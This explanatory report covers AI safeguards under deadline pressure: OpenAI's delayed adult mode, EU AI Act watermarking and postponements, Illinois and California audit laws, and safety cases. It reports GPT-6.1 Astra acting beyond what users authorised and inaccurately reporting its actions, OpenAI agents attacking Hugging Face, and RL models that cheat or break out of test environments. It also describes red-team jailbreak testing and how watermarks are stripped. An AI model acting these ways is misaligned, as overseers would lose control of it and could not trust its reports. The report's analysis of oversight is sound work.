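In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica and other adult content to adults, with a launch expected in December. *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* (Shrivastava) reports that he then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 so staff could focus on the main product. In March OpenAI postponed it again without setting a new date.

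OpenAI's age prediction classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder relays this figure along with an estimate of about 100 million weekly users under 18. If the rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors could have opened adult mode. A summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says the system had this error rate "at one point" and that OpenAI slowed the rollout of age checks to improve their accuracy, so the rate may have fallen since. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed adult mode in January.

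OpenAI's rule, which it repeated to Fortune (2025), is to treat users of uncertain age as minors. This doesn't help when the system classifies a minor as an adult with high confidence.

OpenAI had already begun using age prediction for its ordinary protections in January. This was reasonable even if the system still missed 12% of minors, because those minors were no worse off than before. Using the same system for adult mode would have newly exposed the minors it missed to adult content.

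An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was delaying adult mode to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users", and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. OpenAI didn't publicly blame the error rate. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes the later decision to shelve the feature indefinitely to safety concerns among staff and investors and to business strategy. On September 6, 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

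The delay did OpenAI little harm because Altman had set the date himself and no law required the feature. Adults who wanted it were disappointed, but they lost nothing they already had. A launch that let millions of minors into erotic chats could have hurt OpenAI far more than the delay did, especially when it was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' safety.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also shelved a model that did badly in safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, 2026. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was designed to do complex work with less human help, but in internal tests it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI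 shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The new model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, but it did worse on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the Journal didn't identify those evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from acting without permission.

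OpenAI could wait because it already had strong models on sale. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. Releasing GPT-6.1 would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation, because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. It also mattered that the tests gave a clear bad result before the launch. Outside testers had been unable to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI may have found that missing result easier to accept than a bad one.

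Although OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, it accepted a short delay and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The article gives no scores for staying within authorised limits or reporting honestly, the two weaknesses that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1.

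## What did the European Union do when safeguards and standards were not ready?

Parts of the EU's AI Act were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards and national regulators they depended on were not ready. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and gave existing generators of text, images, audio and video four more months to start marking their output as AI-generated. The law that made these changes also banned AI systems that make certain sexual images, though whether a general-purpose image tool is banned depends on how well its safeguards work.

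### What the marking rule requires

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) quotes the central requirement of Article 50(2). Generated content must carry a machine-readable mark and be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In plain terms, software should be able to find the mark, different companies' tools should work together, the mark should survive normal handling, and detectors should rarely be wrong.

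Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A provider must do more than add a mark, but one whose marks often disappear may still comply if nobody can do much better.

The duty to add marks falls on the company that offers the finished app or website, even if another company developed the model inside it. A small business that builds an image app on someone else's model has to add the marks itself or make sure the model adds them. A separate rule requires businesses that publish deepfakes to label them visibly.

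### How marks get lost

An image file can hold text alongside the picture, such as the name of the program that made it. This metadata is simple to add, but Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that anyone can easily change or delete it, and that social media platforms often strip it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Under C2PA, a standard developed by an industry coalition, the program can add a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering, but this doesn't stop anyone from deleting the metadata altogether.

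A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. The program changes pixels or sound frequencies too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news article, watermarks like Google's SynthID survive cropping, resizing, compression and screenshots. A deliberate attack is harder to survive than these everyday edits, though, and a watermark is useful only to someone with the detector. Meta said it watermarked its images but hadn't shared a detector when Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote, so outsiders couldn't check.

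Text is the hardest kind of content to mark because text copied from a chatbot carries no metadata and has no pixels to adjust. A text watermark instead uses a secret key to make the model slightly more likely to produce certain synonyms and phrases, and a detector with the key looks for the resulting pattern.

In a simplified example, the key treats half of all possible words as "preferred" at each step. Ordinary text uses preferred words 50% of the time by chance, while the watermarked model uses them 60% of the time.

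| Text | Preferred words | Share of ordinary texts with at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watermarked words | 12 | 25% |
| 200 watermarked words | 120 | 0.3% |
| The same 200 words after someone replaces half | 110 | 9% |
| 1,000 watermarked words | 600 | Almost none |

Twenty words give a watermark detector almost no evidence. Two hundred words give fairly strong evidence, but a university that used that level of evidence as its threshold would wrongly flag about 30 of 10,000 honest essays of that length. Rewriting half the words makes the evidence much weaker. Infostart adds that the watermark can disappear if someone translates the text into English and back, or runs it through another model on their own computer. The watermark therefore mainly detects chatbot answers that people paste unchanged.

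### Guidance 13 days before the duty

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2026 | The European Commission released draft guidelines on Article 50 |
| June 10, 2026 | The Commission published the final code of practice on marking |
| July 20, 2026 | The Commission released the guidelines |
| July 27, 2026 | The amending law entered into force |
| August 2, 2026 | The marking duty began for new systems |
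| December 2, 2026 | The duty began for older systems, and the new image bans took effect |
| February 2, 2027 | Companies that signed the code must make their watermark detection tools interoperable |

The guidelines appeared 13 days before the duty first applied. They aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the law, including which systems and kinds of content it covers. Companies that had followed the drafts had more time to prepare. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission also consulted on two drafts of the code in the six months before the final version.

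Providers with older products couldn't be sure of the four-month grace period until late July, six days before the August date. Before the amending law took effect, the legal site Mondaq warned that the original schedule would remain in force until it did.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, says the grace period gives providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market". A company that launched an image generator on August 1 had four months to start marking its output, while one that launched on August 3 had to mark it from the first day. This gave developers a reason to launch early with unmarked output, though there is no evidence here that any did.

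### A code that expects two marks

The code of practice sets out specific techniques for complying with the law's general wording. The code states that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for content that people might share online, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Providers that sign the code therefore agree to use at least two layers of machine-readable marking for most content, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

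The second layer helps if the two marks tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose metadata survives in 40% of shared images and a watermark in 80%. If the failures are independent, at least one mark survives in 88% of images (1 − 0.6 × 0.2). But someone who wants to hide an image's origin will try to remove both, so the second layer adds much less protection against deliberate deception.

The code is less strict for text, requiring only one technique for plain text that can't carry metadata. William Fry notes that it requires no watermark below 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, although the law itself has no exception based on length. The code's threshold makes technical sense because short texts give a detector little evidence, but it also exempts many social media posts and product reviews from watermarking.

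Other parts of the code are meant to keep marks in place after the first user receives the content. Signatories agree not to intentionally remove existing metadata marks from content that someone feeds into their systems. They must also forbid users to deliberately strip metadata, according to the IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata. Such terms are unlikely to stop scammers, though they may discourage businesses.

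The code also requires signatories to offer a tool that checks whether content is synthetic, with free and unlimited access for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. These tools don't have to be interoperable until February 2027, two months after the last marking deadline. Until then, a journalist who doesn't know which program made a picture may have to try each company's detector.

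Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are good enough, and William Fry says they may receive more requests for information. Mondaq cautions that following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. In principle, regulators could therefore still act against a signatory whose marks don't work.

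### How many image generators had marks

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators in 2025, before the duty applied. They made at least two images with each, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA information and invisible watermarks that had public detectors. They also read each provider's documentation and any available code.

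| Type of system | Systems tested | Marks on at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 |
| Apps that connect to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps that don't disclose whose model they use | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 |

The total of 38% includes five systems that marked only some of their images. Without them, the total falls to 14 systems, or 28%. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, the easiest mark to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both. Four others combined C2PA metadata with a digital fingerprint, which lets software match an image against a database.

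The weakest results came from the smaller businesses and hosted models that depend on large developers' technology. Several developers marked images in their own products, but the marks often didn't appear when someone else used the same model. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that developers build robust watermarks into their models, so that a small provider's images would be marked unless the provider removed the watermark. The AI Act doesn't require this, because its marking duty applies to finished systems.

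The audit may have missed undisclosed watermarks, and some metadata may have been lost when the researchers saved images from services without a download button. The audit covered only images, and the researchers expected video, audio and text to be harder still.

The audit is a baseline and doesn't measure how many providers were ready by December 2, 2026. The available evidence from around that date is more about plans and institutions than working marks. Uuk reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text. By November 18, 103 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed the part of the code for providers. Signing is only a promise to comply, and the small apps that did worst in 2025 may be the least likely to sign.

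Infostart's article, published on December 3, describes what detectors look for but does not report testing whether particular products carried the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool, so other researchers could repeat the audit, but they would have to add newer watermarks and develop separate tests for text, audio and video.

Some regulators weren't fully ready either. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator PTS was responsible for checking the marks, but only until December 31, 2026, four weeks after the duty began to apply to older systems. Dagens PS reports that PTS would then merge into a new agency whose instructions didn't include supervision under the AI Act. Sweden could still assign the job, but a provider might reasonably have doubted that anyone would check its marks in January. Poland's supervisor, by contrast, had been able to inspect companies and issue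 fines since October 28.

### Why the high-risk rules moved

The longer postponements concern AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The EU postponed the rules for one group, which includes systems for hiring, credit decisions, education and access to essential services, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It postponed the rules for a second group, AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028. Providers in both groups will have to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight.

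The European Parliament and Council say the delay was mainly because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. In a statement quoted by Dagens PS, Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's negotiators, said the EU was pressing "the pause button" on the AI Act and reducing bureaucracy.

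There is also a good safety argument for the delay. Without standards, each company has to guess what good risk management looks like, and may write documents that satisfy a lawyer without making the system safer. Nobody can check the work properly until there are assessors. Edelman studied a similar situation, in which employers responded to a vague law by creating visible structures. Rushed compliance work could also be wasted if a standard published six months later requires something different.

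The most obvious argument against delay is that people are less protected in the meantime. If a faulty hiring system rejects someone in early 2027, that person will lack protections that the original timetable would have provided. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply, but the person may find it harder to prove what went wrong if the provider had no duty to document the system.

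The delay can also have effects long after December 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin generally don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same type and model under this exemption. For example, a company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 and never changes it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, but an identical system launched in January 2028 must comply. Under the original timetable, both would have had to comply. Developers update software often, so many older systems may lose the exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

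Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that the postponement let their competitors put off. Next time, they may wait to see whether the date moves. Mondaq warns that companies treating the extra 16 months as a cancellation will face the same obligations with less time to build the necessary controls.

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished. Under the amending law, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, and some of them have deadlines. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first group's rules apply. That is much better than 13 days, but it leaves little time if the guidance is late.

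There is a strong case for postponing the high-risk rules if the extra time produces usable standards and working regulators. But the delay does more harm than its length suggests because existing systems are exempt. The EU could have reduced that harm by requiring older systems to comply eventually, as it did with marking.

### A ban that depends on whether safeguards work

Unlike the marking rule, the EU's bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect for old and new systems on the same day.

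The ban on intimate images applies to realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover other partial nudity, so many pictures of adults in bikinis or underwear, like those that users made with Grok in January, would fall outside it. It also excludes cartoonish and physically impossible images.

A provider that builds a system to make the forbidden material breaks the law regardless of what filters it adds. A general image tool must have safeguards that "reliably prevent" forbidden output that is foreseeable and that people can reproduce without significant technical changes to the system. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

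This is much more demanding than a simple duty to install a filter by a certain date:

| Question | A duty to have a filter by December 2 | The EU's test |
|---|---|---|
| Is a weak filter enough? | Yes | No, if the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible |
| Do foreseeable tricks by users count? | No | Yes |
| Must the provider act on new workarounds? | No | Yes, with reasonable corrections |
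| What should an inspector look for? | The filter | What the system still produces, and evidence that the safeguards work |

The law sets no maximum failure rate for a safeguard to count as reliable. In their explanatory notes, the Parliament and Council call safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. "Sufficiently reduce" sounds weaker than "reliably prevent", and a company could use that wording to defend a filter that sometimes fails.

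Suppose a filter blocks 99% of 100,000 attempts a week. It still lets through 1,000 images. The provider would satisfy a duty to have a filter, but whether it met the EU's test would probably depend on what competitors can do. If their filters let through only ten images from the same attempts, the provider would struggle to call its own safeguards state of the art. The standard can also rise, so a filter that was adequate at launch may not be a year later.

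A provider can easily tell whether it has installed a filter, but it can't know in advance whether a regulator will find the filter reliable enough, so cautious companies may block legitimate medical or artistic images. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans, so William Fry treats the law's explanatory notes as an important guide for now. The EU had postponed its high-risk rules partly because standards were missing, but it let this ban begin without detailed guidance. This different treatment is easier to defend because the harm is severe and well documented, and companies already have filters and refusal training.

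Safeguards against child abuse material are also legally difficult to verify, because a tester who succeeds in producing it may commit a crime. The amending law allows for testing where national law provides a defence for it, so how freely a developer can check its safeguards may depend on the country where the testers work.

William Fry advises providers to keep an assessment of whether forbidden output is foreseeable, evidence of their safeguards and tests, and a process for handling reports of misuse. Together these would resemble a small safety case. But the ban doesn't require a regulator to approve that evidence before release, so a provider could still launch with a weak filter and hope that nobody finds the failures. The EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises and can appoint outside experts to help, but it would still have to choose which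 systems to examine.

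## Which rules favour a safeguard that works over one that arrives on time?

A developer that must either miss a deadline or release an untested safeguard weighs the consequences of being late against the chance that someone will expose a defect and the consequences if they do. Rules can change each of these. Audits make exposure more likely, fines and lawsuits make it more expensive, and a well-designed deadline reduces the penalty for lateness if the company uses the extra time to test. A rule can also forbid release until the developer has shown that the safeguard works, which removes the choice.

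### What auditors in Illinois will check

In the earlier numerical example, a company released an untested safeguard when outsiders had a 20% chance of exposing a defect, but would have tested it first if the chance had been 30%. An independent audit could raise the chance by that much, provided the auditor looks for defects in the safeguard.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act covers the same companies as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks.

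The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack a filter or measure how often it works.

The company's own framework therefore largely determines whether the audit covers performance. If the company promises to launch a model only after outside experts have spent 100 hours trying to break its filters, the auditor can ask for the experts' records. If it promises only to consider outside testing as appropriate, the auditor has almost nothing to check. This adds to the incentive to promise less, which was already evident in Anthropic's thin compliance document in California.

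The same part of the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with that whole part may therefore also have to ask what evidence the company had for its public claims.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That is a fair reading, but a process can operate as intended and still produce a filter that fails. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* overstates the law by reporting that companies must prove their most powerful systems safe before public release, which could falsely reassure readers. The Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by launch, but it sets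 no level of safety that a model must reach.

The audit also covers only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists three routes to such harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that an AI commits without human oversight, and a model that escapes control. ChatGPT's alerts to parents and Grok's image filters are therefore outside the audit.

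A yearly audit can also come too late. A company could launch a weak safeguard in February and repair it before the auditor arrives in November. The auditor might still find that the company broke its framework in February, but that would not help people who had relied on the safeguard in the meantime.

### California's rules for auditors

California regulates the auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Two laws of September 9, 2026 divide the work.

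The first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. They must report whether the company followed its own safety protocols, so this law too is mostly about procedures.

AB 1405 requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but a registered auditor would have to report such a gap.

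The second law, SB 813, comes closer to addressing whether a safeguard works. It creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system itself. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for choosing the organizations. But the law explicitly lets companies decline to use one, so a developer that expects a bad result can avoid being assessed. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary.

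An earlier version of the law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek a certificate, but little to lose from a defect that the certifier missed. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle it. Judges can therefore give a company credit for an audit without treating it as proof of safety, as some judges did with grievance procedures in employment cases.

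Legislators also dropped a distinction that could have helped users. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft with two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for systems that substantially exceed them. Careful developers could have advertised that they met the second set.

### Who audits, and who pays them

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors to companies, but neither Illinois nor California does so.

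AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work, and bars a company's former employees from auditing matters they were responsible for there within the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company the day after finishing.

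There may also be too few auditors. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Strict independence rules make this shortage worse, because people who understand the models have often worked for a developer.

Illinois's audit duty starts on California's deadline for publishing its criteria for verification organisations, a year before California's register has to open. The first auditors will therefore start work before California has any experience of judging who is competent to audit. The EU had a similar problem when it scheduled its high-risk rules before the standards were ready, though Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing and the first audits.

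### From red-team results to a decision to release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and the checking is done before release. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about them for frontier AI as in its early stages.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety case might work. A hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, for example through a cyberattack. The developer can't argue that the model is harmless, so it has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold, T.

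Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, paid to imitate attackers, tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer plots each tester's hours against the number of requests fulfilled to show how much work the safeguards create. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds to their hours the time it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which a separate team measures.

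The developer then estimates how that extra work affects the risk, using one curve for a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work and another for how long novices are willing to keep trying. In a much simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people begin an attempt each year, and one in 100 of those who persist long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Work needed | People who persist | Expected attacks a year | Added by the AI |
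|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 12 months | 5 | 0.05 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 8 months | 8 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| The same assistant after someone finds a jailbreak | 4 months | 30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

If the threshold is 0.05 added attacks a year, the developer may release the assistant only with its safeguards. The last row shows why one test before launch isn't enough. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and use black markets and new jailbreaking methods, as real attackers would. The developer must repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access before the estimated risk passes the threshold.

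Repairs take time, so the developer has to forecast the risk over the period it needs to react. Clymer and colleagues use one month, a figure they call arbitrary. The developer then has to act when a sudden failure could push the risk past 0.05 within the month, even if the current estimate is still below that level.

This method affects the developer's release decision more directly than an audit does. Testing and repair before release make a defect less likely, and a result above the threshold blocks the launch regardless of the consequences of delay.

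### Where a safety case can fail

The conclusion is reliable only if the test requests resemble real ones, the testers are at least as capable as real novices, the model behaves in tests as it does in use, and the safeguards that the testers attack are no stronger than the ones users receive. A safety case for GPT-5.5 built on the AI Security Institute's tests would have lacked support for the last condition.

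Some of the numbers come from surveys of experts. If the experts in the example thought that 16 people, rather than eight, would persist for eight months, the added risk would be 0.11 and the developer couldn't release. A company under pressure to launch might prefer the lower estimate without anyone acting dishonestly. Holden Karnofsky described that kind of pressure at Anthropic. An outside reviewer could at least ask how much the result changes when the uncertain numbers change.

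The method works best for new models and new features. A product that is already causing harm may need a partial filter before its safety case is complete.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

OpenAI moved the checkpoint to an earlier stage after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and it may learn to cheat or to break out of its test environment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

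The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines, under which developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating, use their own models to attack the test environment to find gaps, store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the release of a model to employees or customers.

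A clear advantage of a check during training is that the company usually hasn't announced a launch date yet. If it stops, it loses time and perhaps its lead over a rival, but it doesn't break a public promise. By the time a model is ready to ship, customers and investors may be expecting it.

By November 18 OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also says these requirements slow the company's releases. But the reviewers are mostly insiders. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee it. The company therefore still writes the safety case and judges it, and no regulator could punish it for dropping the policy.

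In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI's September proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead of where we are today". He also welcomed a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a standards body by early 2027. Common standards could make delay less of a disadvantage, since a developer that stops to test would know that its main rivals have to do the same. The standards could also be weak, because the companies would be writing them for themselves.

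### Penalties for misleading claims

Rules that penalise a company after release give it more to lose if its safeguard is found not to work. They can punish the company for what it said about the safeguard, or make it pay for the harm when the safeguard fails.

SB 315 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that never tested its filter might truthfully say that it didn't know about a defect. But it would also have to show that its confidence in the filter was reasonable, which should be harder without any tests. Courts will have to decide how much checking a company must do to meet that standard.

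Only the attorney general can sue, and the fines are small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Every company the audit rules cover takes in more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so a first fine would be less than a day's revenue and would probably cost the company much less than bad publicity.

Virginia's November 2026 lawsuit over Grok is a more direct test, because it concerns what X told users about a specific safeguard. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The penalty would be $2,500 if a court counted X's announcement as one violation, but $250 million if it counted 100,000 misled users separately. Much of the lawsuit's effect on other developers may depend on how the court counts violations.

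Companies can get around a ban on misleading claims by claiming less. When OpenAI first promised alerts to parents, for instance, it gave no figure that it could fail to meet. Vague promises are less likely to make users overconfident, but they don't improve the safeguard.

### Liability when a safeguard fails

A company can't avoid liability for harm by making vaguer promises. The lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, for example, concerns what ChatGPT told their son. In Burnat and Davidson's model of AI vendors, this liability reduces harm even where inspections are weak.

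Real claimants face obstacles that the model simplifies. They have to find out that a safeguard failed, often from records that only the developer holds, and then show that a working one would have made a difference. A parent who never received an alert would have to argue that one would have arrived in time and that they would have acted on it. These cases take years, and a developer trying to meet a deadline next month may give little weight to a judgment that far off.

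The company also has to be able to pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while it faced claims over harm to children. A start-up with $20 million in assets has no more to lose from a $500 million judgment than from a $20 million one, so larger damages won't make it more careful. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged more for untested safeguards, but they would need performance data to set those prices.

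Badly designed liability rules could discourage safeguards. If a company had to pay when its crisis alert failed but owed nothing when it offered no alert, the cheapest choice would be to offer none. Courts can avoid this by asking whether the whole product was reasonably safe, and counting a partial safeguard in the company's favour to the extent that it reduced the danger.

### Designing a better deadline

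Legislators who want tested safeguards can also change what a deadline demands, most simply by setting several dates. SB 315 requires companies to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 but doesn't require a framework or an audit until a year later. For a safeguard such as crisis alerts, a law could require a basic version on the first date, with a notice of its known gaps. The developer would publish its own test results by the second date, and an outside tester would confirm them by the third. If only the first date carried a penalty, developers would have little reason to meet the later ones, so the heaviest penalty should come last.

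A law can also make a duty begin a set time after the technical standard is published, such as 12 months, so that companies still get the full year if the standard is late. But whoever writes the standard then also controls the date, and industry usually helps to write it. SB 813, for instance, puts engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups alongside safety experts. A final date on which the duty applies even without a standard would limit the delay.

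A regulator could also grant an extension only to a developer that restricts the unprotected product in the meantime. In the earlier example, releasing now had an expected cost of 10 units and missing the date cost 12, so the developer released. Suppose it can get more time by switching off the risky feature, at 1.5 units of lost revenue a week. Four weeks of testing would cost 6 units, plus the remaining 2 units of expected loss from defects. The total of 8 is less than the 10 for releasing now, so the developer tests first. Testing is cheaper for up to about five weeks, and the weekly loss gives the developer a reason to finish.

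The restriction also protects users from the feature while they wait, as long as it applies to everyone, unlike X's paywall. The method is unsuitable when suddenly losing the product would harm people, as losing an AI companion might harm some teenagers.

Finally, a deadline can require a company to publish an error rate instead of releasing a feature. OpenAI would then have had to report what share of test crises produced an alert within an hour, how many alerts were false, and how many teenagers' accounts the system covered. Parents and journalists could see a bad result as easily as a missed date. But a company that chose its own test cases could choose easy ones, so an outside body should choose them and set their number. A detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points with 20 tests and about 3.5 with 500.

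The strongest objection to flexible dates is that they reward delay. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, for example, rewarded companies that hadn't prepared. Fixed dates also prevent open-ended waits, which critics complained about at the FDA before it had deadlines. An extension answers much of this objection if it costs the company money every week.

Where people need some protection immediately, a regulator could keep the fixed date and require an independent retest within a month. Cohen and colleagues suggested a similar second review for drugs approved in a rush, but here the safeguard would stay in use during the retest.

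### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it changes for the developer | How it could fail | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Raises the chance of exposure | Auditors check procedures, not performance | Argument; compulsory audits start in 2028 |
| Safety case before release | Lowers the chance of a defect | The developer judges its own assumptions | OpenAI says its version slows releases |
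| Penalties for misleading claims | Raise the cost of exposure | Companies make vaguer claims | Argument; no ruling yet on Grok |
| Liability for harm | Raises the cost of exposure | Cases are slow, and some companies can't pay | A theoretical model |
| Extension with a restricted product | Makes lateness cheaper, but not free | The restriction is too weak | Argument |
| Published error rates | Raise the chance of exposure | Companies choose easy tests | Outside tests have prompted some repairs |

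The most direct evidence favours testing the safeguard itself. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the AI Security Institute broke them, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its own tests. These are a few cases, mostly from one company that chose to publish them, and they don't show how a legal duty would affect less willing developers. They support rules on audits and error rates only if those rules require performance tests, and SB 315 doesn't.

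The evidence on deadlines is less direct, because the drug studies didn't test staged dates or conditional extensions. Illinois's audits will provide some new data from 2028, because companies must publish a redacted copy of each report. But a finding of few deviations could mean either that developers kept demanding promises or that they made easy ones.
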